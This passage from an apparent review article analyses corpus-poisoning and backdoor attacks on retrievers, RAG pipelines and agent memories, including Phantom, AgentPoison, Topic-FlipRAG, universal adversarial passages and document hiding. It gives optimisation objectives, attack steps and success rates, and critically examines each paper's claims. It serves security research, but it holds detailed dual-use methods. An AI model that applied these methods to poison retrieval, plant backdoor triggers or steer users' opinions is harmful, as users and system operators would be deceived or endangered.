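The attack on DPR needed a 256-token prefix to reach even these rates. Longer prefixes also worked better on Contriever. In an experiment with the trigger "Xbox", the adversarial passage reached the top five for 18% of queries with a 32-token prefix, 44% with 64 tokens, and 96% with 128.

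Repeating the trigger word many times before the payload never put the passage in the top five for any of the three names in the table. A passage that just repeats "Xbox" matches each question about the Xbox less closely than a genuine answer does, unlike a passage that copies the whole question.

The evidence is much weaker for the other half of the objective, keeping the inserted document out of unrelated results. Chaudhari and colleagues do not report how often queries without the trigger word retrieve it. Their evidence is a demonstration on Nvidia's ChatRTX, in which they added one document to about 50,000 Enron emails and used "credit" as the trigger word. A finance question without the word did not retrieve the document, but similar questions with the word did, and the language model then printed the emails it had retrieved.

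The attack on ChatRTX worked even though Chaudhari and colleagues did not know its retriever and built their prefix on Contriever. In their controlled tests, passages built on Contriever reached the top five on Contriever-MS only 16% of the time, and never on DPR or ANCE. ChatRTX's collection was far smaller than MS MARCO, so the document may have faced less competition, or ChatRTX's retriever may resemble Contriever. There were too few successful queries to tell which. The attack did transfer to a different corpus, since a passage built with MS MARCO queries reached the top five for every test query on Natural Questions.

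After retrieval, the attack's success depended on the instruction and the language model. Four small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, produced the negative opinion for 80% to 96% of queries and never did so without the attack. An instruction to refuse to answer succeeded for 67% to 100% of queries, but the two Gemma models in this group declined about half of the same queries even without the attack. When tested on larger models without the string meant to overcome safety training, the refusal attack succeeded for 51% to 68% of queries with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 25% with GPT-4. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

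### AgentPoison: a phrase the attacker chooses

Phantom's attacker uses a word that users already type as the trigger. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker invents the trigger phrase, which makes retrieval easier but requires the phrase to appear in the user's query.

The targets are software agents that keep a memory of past tasks. Each entry pairs an earlier request with the action the agent took. For a new request, the agent finds the entries with the most similar requests and gives them to its language model as examples to follow. The attacker inserts a few entries in which the request contains the trigger phrase and the action is harmful, such as deleting a patient's record. For a driving agent, Chen and colleagues took genuine entries in which stopping was the right action and added the phrase to the request, so that the model would associate the phrase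 with stopping.

The attacker optimises the phrase t on a sample Q of ordinary requests. The attacker first groups the vectors of the genuine entries into N clusters with centres c₁ to c_N, and then looks for the phrase that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert e(q\oplus t)-c_n\rVert\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert e(q\oplus t)-\bar e_t\rVert$$

Here ē_t is the average vector of the requests that contain the phrase, and λ is a weight. The first sum pushes these requests away from everything in the memory, and the second pulls them together, so that a request with the phrase lands near the others whatever else it contains. Further constraints keep the phrase fairly readable and make sure the language model takes the harmful action.

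Most attackers cannot change the query vectors, so they have to place a passage close to them, in a region full of genuine passages that answer those queries. AgentPoison's attacker also moves the query, using a trigger phrase that shifts its vector into an empty region. The inserted entries contain the same phrase and so land in that region too, where no genuine entry is close enough to outrank them. Requests without the phrase still retrieve ordinary entries, which also meets Phantom's second requirement.

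Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with two retrievers and two language models.

| Agent | Entries in memory | Inserted entries | Poisoning rate | Length of phrase | Retrieval success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | about 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 6 tokens | 78–84% |
| Question answering | about 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 5 tokens | 58–67% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 2 tokens | 97–100% |

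The paper's summary gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, which holds for two of the agents but not for the one that manages health records. A retrieval counted as successful only if every retrieved entry came from the attacker. This rule is stricter than appeared@k when an agent retrieves many entries, and two inserted entries can satisfy it only if the agent retrieves at most two.

An experiment that removed parts of the objective supports the geometric explanation. Without the term that pushes requests into an empty region, retrieval success with GPT-3.5 and one type of retriever fell from 80% to 57% for the driving agent, from 66% to 26% for question answering and from 99% to 66% for health records. The attack lowered the agents' accuracy on requests without the phrase by only 0.74 percentage points on average across all the tests. This drop only indirectly measures how well the attack stays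 out of other results, but it covers whole test sets, unlike Phantom's demonstration.

The attack success rate above 80% claimed in the summary refers to retrieval, which succeeded in 81% of cases on average. The attack achieved its final effect, such as a dangerous change of course, in an average of 63% of cases. Even that average overstates the attack's effect on the question-answering agent, because any wrong or unhelpful answer counted as a success, and the agent failed to answer between a third and a half of the questions correctly even without an attack.

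Phrases optimised on one retriever generally worked on others, including an OpenAI embedding model whose weights are secret. Phantom, by contrast, transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a phrase unusual enough to occupy its own region in one model will also be unusual in another model that learned from similar data.

The attack's weak point is the trigger phrase, because nobody would type five tokens of unrelated names by accident. The paper's list of assumptions covers write access to the memory and the retriever's weights, but not how the phrase gets into a user's request. The phrase must also survive until the search. When Chen and colleagues inserted three random letters into it, retrieval success for the driving agent fell from 80% to 47%. Rewording the whole request before the search cut retrieval success from 99% to 34% for the health-records agent, but raised it from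 66% to 94% for question answering.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memories, removes this control. Its attacker tampers with something the agent reads during one session, and the agent itself writes the result into its memory. The attacker does not alter users' requests and so cannot steer later ones into an empty region, which means the poisoned memory has to resemble something users will ask anyway.

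### Topic groups in web search

Research on search rankings defines the group in a third way, by the topic of the queries. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a website owner who wants one page to rank higher for a list of queries on one topic. An example is a shoe seller who wants clicks from people searching for running shoes or hiking shoes. The attacker edits an existing page and can see how the search engine ranks it, but not the scores or the model's weights.

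The attack targets a reranker, a model that reads the query and a document together and reorders the results of an earlier search. In these experiments, the reranker reordered BM25's top 100 documents, so the attacker was trying to raise the rank of a page already in the list.

Liu and colleagues formed the query groups in two ways. For ClueWeb09-B, a collection of 50 million web pages, they used 50 topics from a 2012 search competition whose organisers had listed several subtopics for each, which gave about six queries per group. For each of 200 MS MARCO queries, they used an embedding model to find the 100 most similar queries in a search log, then drew 19 at random to make a group of 20. Because the MS MARCO groups are based on embedding similarity, they are closer to the groups in a concept attack than the word "topic" suggests.

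For each group they chose ten documents with an average rank between 95 and 100. The attacker could either add five words at the start of a document or replace 50 words with synonyms. It first trained a substitute model to imitate the target's rankings, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to choose edits that helped across the group. The table gives the results on MS MARCO, with a simple comparison method in the first row. The last column shows how many edited documents a spam detector flagged at its strictest setting.

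| Edit | Rose for every query in the group | Average places gained | Reached the top 10 | Flagged as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five words copied at random from the queries | 33.9% | 32.6 | 4.3% | 80.2% |
| Five optimised words | 48.6% | 36.7 | 6.5% | 38.3% |
| 50 optimised synonyms | 40.1% | 27.8 | 1.5% | 25.6% |

A gain of 37 places moves a document from about rank 97 to about rank 60, where few people would see it. Copying words from the queries gained nearly as many places, so optimisation mainly made the edits harder to detect. The smaller groups on ClueWeb09-B were easier to cover, and five optimised words raised 70% of documents for every query. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the attack on the same queries, so these rates do not show whether a document would also rise for a new query on the topic.

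*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to RAG. The attacker wants the system to take one side of a controversial subject, such as the regulation of genetic testing, across the many questions a user might ask about it. It builds on *FlippedRAG* (2025), an opinion-manipulation attack that trained a substitute for the target's retriever on the results the retriever returned.

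The attacker starts with a document that already argues for the desired side. A language model lists the main points the group's queries raise, finds those the document neglects, and adds them through synonyms, rewritten sentences and short additions. The edits may change at most about a fifth of the text and must preserve its meaning and stance. The attacker then adds ten tokens, optimised on a public ranking model to raise the document's average score over the group, and puts the document into the corpus.

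Gong and colleagues also used two kinds of query group. On MS MARCO, they clustered similar queries and kept 29 deliberately varied clusters of about 22 queries each. For each of more than 80 subjects from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against public policies, they had GPT-4o write 40 questions a user might ask, then removed near-duplicates. The average similarity between questions in a group was about 0.5 for MS MARCO and 0.7 for ProCon, so one document had to cover a narrower range of questions in the ProCon test.

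For each group of queries on MS MARCO, Gong and colleagues attacked the passage with the worst average rank among the top 1,000 and measured its rise on a model whose weights they had. The passage rose by 521 places on average and entered the top 50 for 18% of queries. PoisonedRAG's method, applied by copying one query from the group in front of the passage, raised it by 74 places and into the top 50 for 3%. These results don't show that a RAG system would retrieve the passage, since their system retrieved only three passages.

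In the ProCon tests, the attacker edited the five least relevant documents on the desired side for each subject. On the model that supplied the gradients, that side's share of the top three passages rose by 45 percentage points when the attacker opposed a proposal and by 37 points when the attacker supported it. On Contriever, whose weights the attacker had not used, the gains were 26 and 22 points.

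Gong and colleagues scored each answer as 0 for opposition, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support. Under attack, scores changed by an average of 0.49 with Qwen2.5 and 0.48 with Llama 3.1, both small open models. Scores varied by about 0.23 without any attack, so the attack itself added only 0.26 and 0.24, about half of the total change. PoisonedRAG's method added about 0.1. Gong and colleagues also report that people's own views shifted by more than 16% after they used the poisoned system.

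### What each definition demands

An attacker who targets a word can build the passage from unrelated queries with the word added, without any real questions about the brand. An attacker who targets a concept has to collect or invent questions about the subject. But Phantom's attacker depends on a retriever whose vectors respond strongly to the chosen word, and has to find out which words qualify.

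AgentPoison's attacker can make almost any retriever respond, but needs a route into the system besides the memory. Someone who supplies a prompt template that many people paste into their requests would have one, but someone who can only edit a public web page would not.

A topic attack doesn't require the user to include particular words in a query, but the attacker needs a list of queries that represents the topic and a document that will still look plausible after it is edited. Whoever chooses the queries also sets the difficulty of the task, since a document can cover twenty near-identical questions more easily than twenty varied ones.

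## Any question at all: universal adversarial passages

A universal attacker tries to get inserted passages into as many people's results as possible, whatever they search for, to spread spam or propaganda or to make the search engine useless. The standard example is the attack that Zhong and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in December 2023.

Their attacker has the retriever's weights and a large sample of real queries. They built passages from the training queries of Natural Questions (132,803) or MS MARCO (532,761) and tested them on 3,452 and 6,980 held-out queries respectively. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes the query assumption as access to a complete training set of queries. Anyone can download both sets, which makes the assumption less demanding, but queries that resemble what the users of one particular system ask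 are harder to get.

The attacker starts with a random passage from the corpus and changes it one token at a time, for 5,000 steps. At each step, the attacker picks a random position and uses the retriever's gradients to estimate which tokens would bring the passage closer to a batch of 64 queries. The attacker then measures the real effect of the 100 most promising tokens and keeps the best one. To build several passages, the attacker repeats this for each cluster of similar queries. Each finished passage is 50 tokens of gibberish with a few recognisable words, such as basketball terms in a passage built for basketball questions.

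The table gives the share of held-out queries for which at least one adversarial passage reached the top 20, with 1, 10 or 50 passages inserted.

| Retriever | 1 passage: Natural Questions | MS MARCO | 10 passages: Natural Questions | MS MARCO | 50 passages: Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 75.2% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 2.4% | 52.5% | 20.9% | 80.9% | 34.9% |
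| ANCE | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.7% | 2.3% | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 18.8% | 13.9% |

On Contriever, a single meaningless passage appeared in the search results for more than four in five questions. One passage barely worked on any other retriever, but with 500 passages, about 0.02% of the Natural Questions corpus, the attack placed at least one in the results for at least half of the test queries on every retriever in the table.

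Zhong and colleagues' attack failed completely on BM25, the word-matching formula, where the best passage they could find for a cluster was one word repeated 50 times. ColBERT, which stores a vector for each token, was less vulnerable than models that store one vector for the whole passage. With fifty passages, the attack succeeded on 11.5% of Natural Questions queries, or 20.1% when each passage had 250 tokens.

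Most of these passages carried no message. When each one had to open with a fixed sentence of misinformation, the attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

### Passages that work on other subjects

Zhong and colleagues then inserted the 50 passages built from Natural Questions, unchanged, into other collections whose queries the attacker had not seen. In a second test, they inserted only one passage for each test query, the one built for the cluster of training queries most similar to that query.

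| Collection | Texts | All 50 passages | Only the closest cluster's passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 5,416,568 | 97.9% | 82.3% |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 522,391 | 97.2% | 80.2% |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 8,841,823 | 95.3% | 76.3% |
| FiQA (finance) | 57,638 | 94.1% | 74.0% |
| TREC-COVID (medical papers) | 171,332 | 90.0% | 72.0% |
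| SCIDOCS (citations between papers) | 25,657 | 76.1% | 28.6% |
| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 8,674 | 69.6% | 22.2% |

The two smallest collections were the hardest to attack, even though 50 passages make up a far larger share of them. Their queries are the least like the short factual questions in the sample. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words.

The last column shows that the passages also transfer to queries that have little in common with the ones the attacker built them for. On SCIDOCS, the passage for the closest cluster reached 28.6% of the queries, so the other 49 passages accounted for most of the attack's success.

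All of these tests used Contriever, an unusually weak retriever. According to the paper's summary, 50 passages can mislead the retriever on more than 94% of questions about financial documents or in online forums, but this result is for Contriever alone.

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the transfer test with their own optimiser, GASLITE. Their passages also worked on other sets of queries, and did notably better on sets with a single subject, such as finance or science, than on broad ones. They suggest that passages optimised on a varied sample of queries transfer well to narrower sets.

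### The re-test on nine retrievers

Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran the universal attack on the nine retrievers from their single-query experiment. The attacker received 25,000 queries, a random 5% of MS MARCO's training queries, and inserted up to 100 passages, about 0.001% of the corpus. They tested it on all of MS MARCO's roughly 7,000 evaluation queries.

The conditions were stricter than in 2023. Each passage had to open with a payload, the attacker controlled only text, not tokens, and a passage had to reach the top ten instead of the top 20. The table shows appeared@10 with 100 passages. The last column replaces the passages with ideal vectors, each exactly at the average of its query cluster, with no search for words that would produce it.

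| Retriever | Similarity | Zhong and colleagues' method | GASLITE | Ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 4.4% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 2.3% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | cosine | 2.1% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| ANCE | dot product | 5.1% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| E5 | cosine | 1.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| MPNet (dot-product version) | dot product | 1.2% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
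| GTR-T5 | cosine | 0.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| MPNet (cosine version) | cosine | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

GASLITE's success ranged from 0.5% to 19% on seven of the retrievers and was 54% and 94% on the two Contriever models. Ben-Tov and Sharif summarise the result as 5% to 20% for most models, but only four of the nine fall in that range and three fall below it. They also write that query stuffing achieved no visibility, but in their results it reached the top ten for 8% of queries on Arctic, more than the 2023 method did there.

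The older method's success rate on Contriever fell from 98.6% with 50 passages in the original test to 4.4% with 100 in the later one. The stricter cut-off explains little of the drop, since the passages reached even the top 100 for only 12% of queries. The payload and the tokenisation problem probably matter more. The misinformation sentence had made the attack much less successful in the original experiments, and the tokenisation problem had already hurt the method on single queries.

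The ideal vectors help to explain why the other retrievers resisted the attack. On MiniLM and the cosine version of MPNet, even 100 vectors placed exactly at the cluster averages reached barely 1% of queries, so a better search for words would gain the attacker almost nothing. On Arctic and E5, good positions exist, but GASLITE could not find text whose embeddings were close enough to them. A stronger optimiser might therefore do much more damage on these two models than the table suggests. The ideal figures are not a strict ceiling, because other positions might work better than the cluster averages.

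The attack's success also depended on the queries. On Natural Questions, GASLITE reached 45.4% on E5, 41.3% on ANCE and 73.1% on Contriever-MS, all well above the MS MARCO figures. MiniLM stayed at 3.7%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to MS MARCO's harder mix of queries.

### What a result on Contriever can tell

Contriever is a popular test model. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that PoisonedRAG, Phantom and the 2023 universal attack all used it. It is widely downloaded, so an attack on it is a finding in its own right. But it is a poor guide to how other retrievers behave, and how misleading it is depends on the attacker's target.

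When the attack targets a single known query, results from Contriever apply to other retrievers, since GASLITE put its passage first on all nine. Results for universal attacks vary much more. On E5, the middle retriever in the table, the universal attack succeeds about a tenth as often as on Contriever. Someone who tested only one retriever could conclude that 100 passages can take over a search engine or that the attack hardly works, depending on whether they chose Contriever or MiniLM.

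The same caution applies to defences. A defence that works on Contriever may be correcting a weakness that the defender's own retriever never had.

Poor accuracy explains only part of Contriever's weakness. It is the only one of the nine retrievers not trained on MS MARCO, and it scores about half as well as the others on ordinary MS MARCO searches. Contriever-MS was trained on it and searches about as well as the rest, but was still nearly three times as vulnerable as the next most vulnerable retriever.

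### How one vector can be close to many queries

Three properties of a retriever's vectors may explain the differences. One is the length that a passage's vector can reach. With the dot product, the score is

$$e(q)\cdot e(p)=\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(p)\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The query's length is the same for every passage and does not affect the ranking, so the attacker can either narrow the angle or lengthen the passage's vector. No passage can point towards every query at once, and Zhong and colleagues argue that a universal attacker must therefore rely mainly on length.

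In the earlier example, the inserted passage's vector had length 1 and lay halfway between the queries about the bad guy and baking. It scored 0.71 on each query and lost to genuine passages that scored 0.96. If the vector were twice as long, it would score 1.41 on each and rank first for both. Extra length helps only with queries less than 90 degrees away, because beyond that the score is negative and a longer vector lowers it further. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a longer vector doesn't raise the score under that measure.

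The most direct evidence that these adversarial passages depended on the length of their vectors comes from Zhong and colleagues, who shortened every passage vector in Contriever's index that exceeded a fixed length. With the limit at 1.75, the success rate of 50 adversarial passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker who knew about the limit could get around it, because they do not report building new passages against the altered retriever.

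The comparison between models is weaker evidence. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers using the dot product were more vulnerable and attacks succeeded more often on models where the adversarial vectors were longer. In the universal test, GASLITE averaged 41.5% on the four dot-product models and 6.6% on the five cosine models. Excluding the two Contriever models lowers the dot-product average to 9.3% and nearly eliminates the difference. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why the attack could find very long vectors on Contriever but not on the dot-product version of MPNet. Training evidently matters too. Contriever and Contriever-MS share a design and a similarity measure, but in the 2023 test a single passage reached 84.2% of Natural Questions queries on one and 0.5% on the other.

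Another property is anisotropy, which means that a model's vectors crowd together in one direction, so that even unrelated texts have a high similarity. Some algebra shows why this could help an attacker. Suppose that the n target queries have vectors q₁ to qₙ of length 1, with average q̄. The vector of length 1 with the highest average similarity to them points along q̄, and the average similarity it achieves is the length of q̄. That length follows from how similar the queries are to one another:

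$$\lVert\bar q\rVert=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}q_i\cdot q_j}$$

For the two perpendicular queries in the example, the average under the root is 0.5, counting each query's similarity to itself, and its square root is 0.71. With a large number of queries whose average similarity to one another is 0.02, no single passage can have an average similarity to them above 0.14. If the queries' average similarity is 0.70, one passage can reach 0.84.

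Crowding alone does not put an inserted passage in the top ten, because it also raises the scores of genuine passages. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples on E5, the best genuine passage for a question about the name of a film cowboy's horse had a similarity of 0.91. An inserted passage that averages 0.84 would rank below it. The attacker benefits only if crowding narrows the gap between an average position and the best genuine answers.

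Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the similarity of random pairs of texts and found that the cosine models with higher similarities tended to be easier to attack. Their single-query experiment roughly shows how the models differ, since it includes the similarity between each query and an unrelated toxic statement.

| Cosine retriever | Similarity of query and unrelated statement | Universal attack, appeared@10 |
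|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 3.4% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 18.6% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 0.9% |
| MPNet (cosine version) | 0.00 | 0.5% |

The two models with almost no crowding were the hardest to attack, but Arctic does not fit the pattern, and five models are too few to confirm it. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* also reports an experiment in which training a retriever to spread its vectors more evenly brought no consistent gain in robustness, so crowding may be a sign of vulnerability without causing it.

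The third property is that spaces with many dimensions contain a few hubs, vectors that are near neighbours of unusually many others. A universal adversarial passage is in effect an artificial hub. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) shows that an artificial hub can be much stronger than a natural one in a system that finds images from captions. The attacker altered one image using 100 random queries, and it then ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102. Counting the hubs already in a collection is therefore a poor way to predict how well an attack could work.

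The experiment also tested known techniques for reducing natural hubs, and these did not stop artificial hubs aimed at one concept.

One image did far better here than 100 passages did on most text retrievers, partly because an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts but has to replace whole tokens in a text. This can't be the full explanation, because the ideal vectors on MiniLM involved no text and still failed. The models themselves seem to differ in how easily a hub can form. Ben-Tov and Sharif also suggest this, but they present their findings on all of these properties as correlations and leave the causes to later research.

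### Retrievers built on large language models

Most of the retrievers in these experiments are small networks with around 110 million parameters. Many newer ones are adapted large language models with billions. The 2026 study of such retrievers tested six, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and two smaller models. It used an improved version of Zhong and colleagues' method, with full access to each model's weights. The attacker inserted 10 or 50 passages of 50 optimised tokens each. The table gives ASR@20, which here means appeared@20 on held-out queries, averaged over five runs.

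| Retriever | Natural Questions: 10 | 50 | MS MARCO: 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS (smaller model) | 78.8% | 94.8% | 49.0% | 89.3% |
| BGE-M3 (smaller model) | 6.3% | 21.2% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| DIVER | 10.6% | 20.7% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Linq | 4.5% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4% | 11.9% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ReasonIR | 0.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
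| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The study concludes that retrievers built on large language models resist corpus poisoning better than smaller ones. The difference is very large compared with Contriever-MS but much less clear compared with BGE-M3. On Natural Questions, DIVER was more vulnerable than BGE-M3 with 10 passages and about equally vulnerable with 50. On MS MARCO, both DIVER and ReasonEmbed were more vulnerable than BGE-M3 with either number. The size of the headline result therefore again depends on a Contriever model. Contriever-MS is also the only model in the table that uses the dot product, so its results cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the similarity measure.

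The large models also differ widely in how vulnerable they are. Fifty passages appeared in the results for a fifth of Natural Questions queries on DIVER and for none on GTE. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, the two most vulnerable models on MS MARCO, are specialised for queries that require reasoning, but so is ReasonIR, which hardly ever returned an adversarial passage. Vulnerability also depends on the queries. On Linq, ten passages never reached the top 20 for MS MARCO queries but did so for 15.6% of HotpotQA queries. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more robust.

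A rate of zero may mean that the retriever is safe or that the optimiser was too weak. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test on E5, the 2023 method reached 1.4% of queries, GASLITE 9.5% and the ideal vectors 47.1%. On the three newer retrievers from their single-query tests, two of them built on language models, ten GASLITE passages aimed at one concept reached between 20% and 53% of held-out queries on average. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not try a universal attack on these retrievers, and their Qwen3 retriever had 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion in the 2026 study.

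Newer retrievers are thus harder to attack with the kind of method that Zhong and colleagues introduced, though vulnerability varies widely between models. Neither study shows how well these retrievers would resist a universal attack with a stronger optimiser.

An attacker without the target retriever's weights would have little success. In the 2026 study, passages built on one retriever were largely ineffective when inserted into another's corpus. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw some transfer between closely related models, such as the two Contrievers, but it was weaker for universal attacks than for narrower ones. However, the weights of all six large retrievers are freely available, so an attacker who knows which of them a search engine runs can download it and build the passages on it.

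## No queries known: attacks built from the document alone

A universal attacker builds passages from a sample of real queries, but some attackers have no queries and work from a document instead. They assume that some query will retrieve that document, and they exploit its position in the embedding space.

### A document in place of the queries

Without a sample from D, the distribution of targeted queries, an attacker cannot estimate how often an inserted passage would reach the top k, but can work with a distance instead. Given a target document d, the attacker looks for a text a whose vector is close to d's. This limits how far apart the two texts' scores can be, whatever the query q:

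$$\big|\,e(q)\cdot e(a)-e(q)\cdot e(d)\,\big|\;\le\;\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(a)-e(d)\rVert$$

In the two-dimensional example, the passage about Sauron has the vector (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the attacker finds a text at (0.75, 0.66), which is 0.08 away. On the question about the bad guy, the genuine passage scores 0.96 and the new text 0.98. On a question the attacker never thought of, with the vector (1.0, 0.0), they score 0.80 and 0.75. A query that retrieves the genuine passage will therefore probably retrieve the new text too, unless many other passages score between the two.

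An exact copy of the document would be at distance zero from the original, but its readers would get the genuine information. The attacker therefore needs a text that the retriever treats like the document but that reads differently to people.

### Searching among vectors before choosing words

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* studies an attacker who wants to fill search results with useless text. The attacker has the retriever's weights and can add documents but not edit existing ones. "Unsupervised" means the attack uses no queries.

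Earlier methods replace tokens one at a time. The paper objects that the retriever compares vectors for whole texts, so the best choice for a single token may not be the best for the text. Vectors can change by tiny amounts in any direction, which lets an attacker adjust the representation of the entire document at once. The difficulty is getting back from vectors to words. The attack takes three steps:

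1. Train a reconstruction model that reads the retriever's vector for each token of a text and predicts the original tokens. The attacker does this once per retriever. On Natural Questions, these models recovered 98% to 99% of tokens.
2. For each target document, train a small network φ that alters the document's token vectors.
3. Use the reconstruction model to turn the altered vectors into words.

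The second step minimises

$$L=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\varphi(E_d),\,E_d\big)\;-\;\min(\mathrm{CE},\,\lambda)$$

where E_d stands for the document's token vectors. MSE, the mean squared difference, keeps the altered vectors close to the originals. CE, the cross-entropy, is high when the altered vectors no longer predict the original words, so subtracting it rewards different wording. The cap λ, set to 5, stops this reward from overwhelming the first term. A higher cap leaves fewer words in common with the target document.

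This procedure can fail because its first term measures the altered vectors, but the search engine encodes the finished words afresh and may give them a different vector. The reconstruction model's high accuracy was shown only for vectors of genuine text.

### Measuring success without a target query

According to the paper, the attack succeeds when a user reads a highly ranked adversarial document and finds it useless. In the main test, the experimenters drew up to 100 queries from each of six datasets and took the document that the retriever SimLM ranked first for each query. They built an adversarial text from that document alone, without using the query, then checked where that text ranked for the same query.

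The paper defines ASR as the share of queries for which the adversarial text outranks at least one relevant document. The table compares ASR with appeared@10 for both the new attack and a faster version of Zhong and colleagues' method. TREC DL 19 and 20 use the MS MARCO passages but have many more relevance judgements per query. Touché-2020 is a collection of arguments.

| Dataset | Relevant documents per query | ASR: new | ASR: older | Appeared@10: new | Appeared@10: older | Seconds per text: new | Seconds per text: older |
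|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 | 95.4 | 98.4% | 89.9% | 43.4% | 68.2% | 120 | 512 |
| TREC DL 20 | 66.8 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 116 | 450 |
| Touché-2020 | 19.0 | 98.6% | 66.6% | 42.2% | 44.9% | 102 | 231 |
| FiQA | 2.6 | 76.0% | 66.0% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 139 | 770 |
| Quora | 1.6 | 4.3% | 14.0% | 32.0% | 52.7% | 97 | 137 |
| Natural Questions | 1.2 | 41.7% | 55.7% | 49.0% | 77.3% | 128 | 588 |

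This ASR is a poor measure of what users see. When a query has 95 relevant documents, an adversarial text can outrank the lowest-ranked one and still be far down the list. On TREC DL 19, a comparison method that added random noise to the vectors had an ASR of 73.5% but reached the top ten for only 2.3% of queries.

The older method scored higher on appeared@10 across all six datasets, averaging 60% against the new attack's 42%. The paper calls the two comparable, which is fairer for the top 50, where the new attack led on four datasets. Part of the older method's lead may come from testing each candidate text on the retriever itself, which avoids the mismatch between altered vectors and the final words.

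The new attack's clear advantages are speed and fluency. It took an average of 117 seconds per text, compared with 448 for the older method, although the speedup ranged from 1.4 times on Quora to 5.6 times on FiQA. These times exclude training the reconstruction model. The new attack's texts also had lower perplexity, which means a language model could predict them more easily. Their perplexity ranged from 159 to 522, compared with more than 6,000 for the older method on every dataset.

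Three retrieval experts checked 30 texts from each method and judged that 90% of the new attack's texts did not answer the query and 93% did not convey the same information as the target document. But for a crude method that replaced 30% of the document's tokens at random, the figures were 90% and 92%. The crude texts reached SimLM's top ten for only 10% to 22% of queries. When the experimenters tested the same texts on four other ranking models, however, the crude ones had the highest attack success rate of any method. The paper rejects the crude method because its texts keep most of the original words, though that might not matter to an attacker who only wants to frustrate readers.

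A second test comes closer to an attack without queries, because the attacker uses none to choose the targets. The attacker divides the corpus into clusters of similar documents and builds one text from the document nearest each cluster's centre, in the hope that central documents affect many searches. The experimenters ran this attack on Natural Questions, FiQA and Touché-2020 and measured it on all test queries. Success rose with the number of texts, and on Touché-2020 it was already high at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 38 texts. However, this result uses the lenient ASR, which was 41% for random noise in the main test on the same collection, even though the noise never reached the top ten.

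### Making a document disappear

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who hides a document by editing it rather than by pushing other documents above it. A Wikipedia contributor or someone replying in a discussion thread could make such an edit. The attacker adds ten tokens to the end of the document, but knows nothing about the retriever, cannot query it, and cannot see the rest of the corpus or any user's query.

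A promoted passage has to appear in front of a user or a language model, where someone may notice that it is odd. A hidden document does not appear in the results, and Li and colleagues point out that defences which inspect retrieved documents therefore never examine it. But the attack hides only one document, so if other pages contain the same information, the attacker has to edit those as well. The edit also has no effect until the search engine indexes the page again.

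The attacker cannot measure the document's similarity to real queries on the real retriever. They use a freely available language model g as a substitute and look for the edited document d′ that solves

$$\min_{d'}\;\max_{X\in T}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(g(d'),\,g(X)\big)$$

T is the set of all texts on the document's topic. The attacker pushes the document away from whichever text in T is currently closest to it. If that text ends up far from the document, real queries on the topic should be far from it too.

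Nobody can list every text on a topic, so the attacker has a language model read the document and invent queries. Some describe a practical problem the document would help solve, and others paraphrase the document. The attacker then alternates between changing the ten added tokens to push the document away from the queries and changing the queries to bring them back towards the document. The edit therefore has to work against queries that adapt to it. The process takes about 23 seconds per document.

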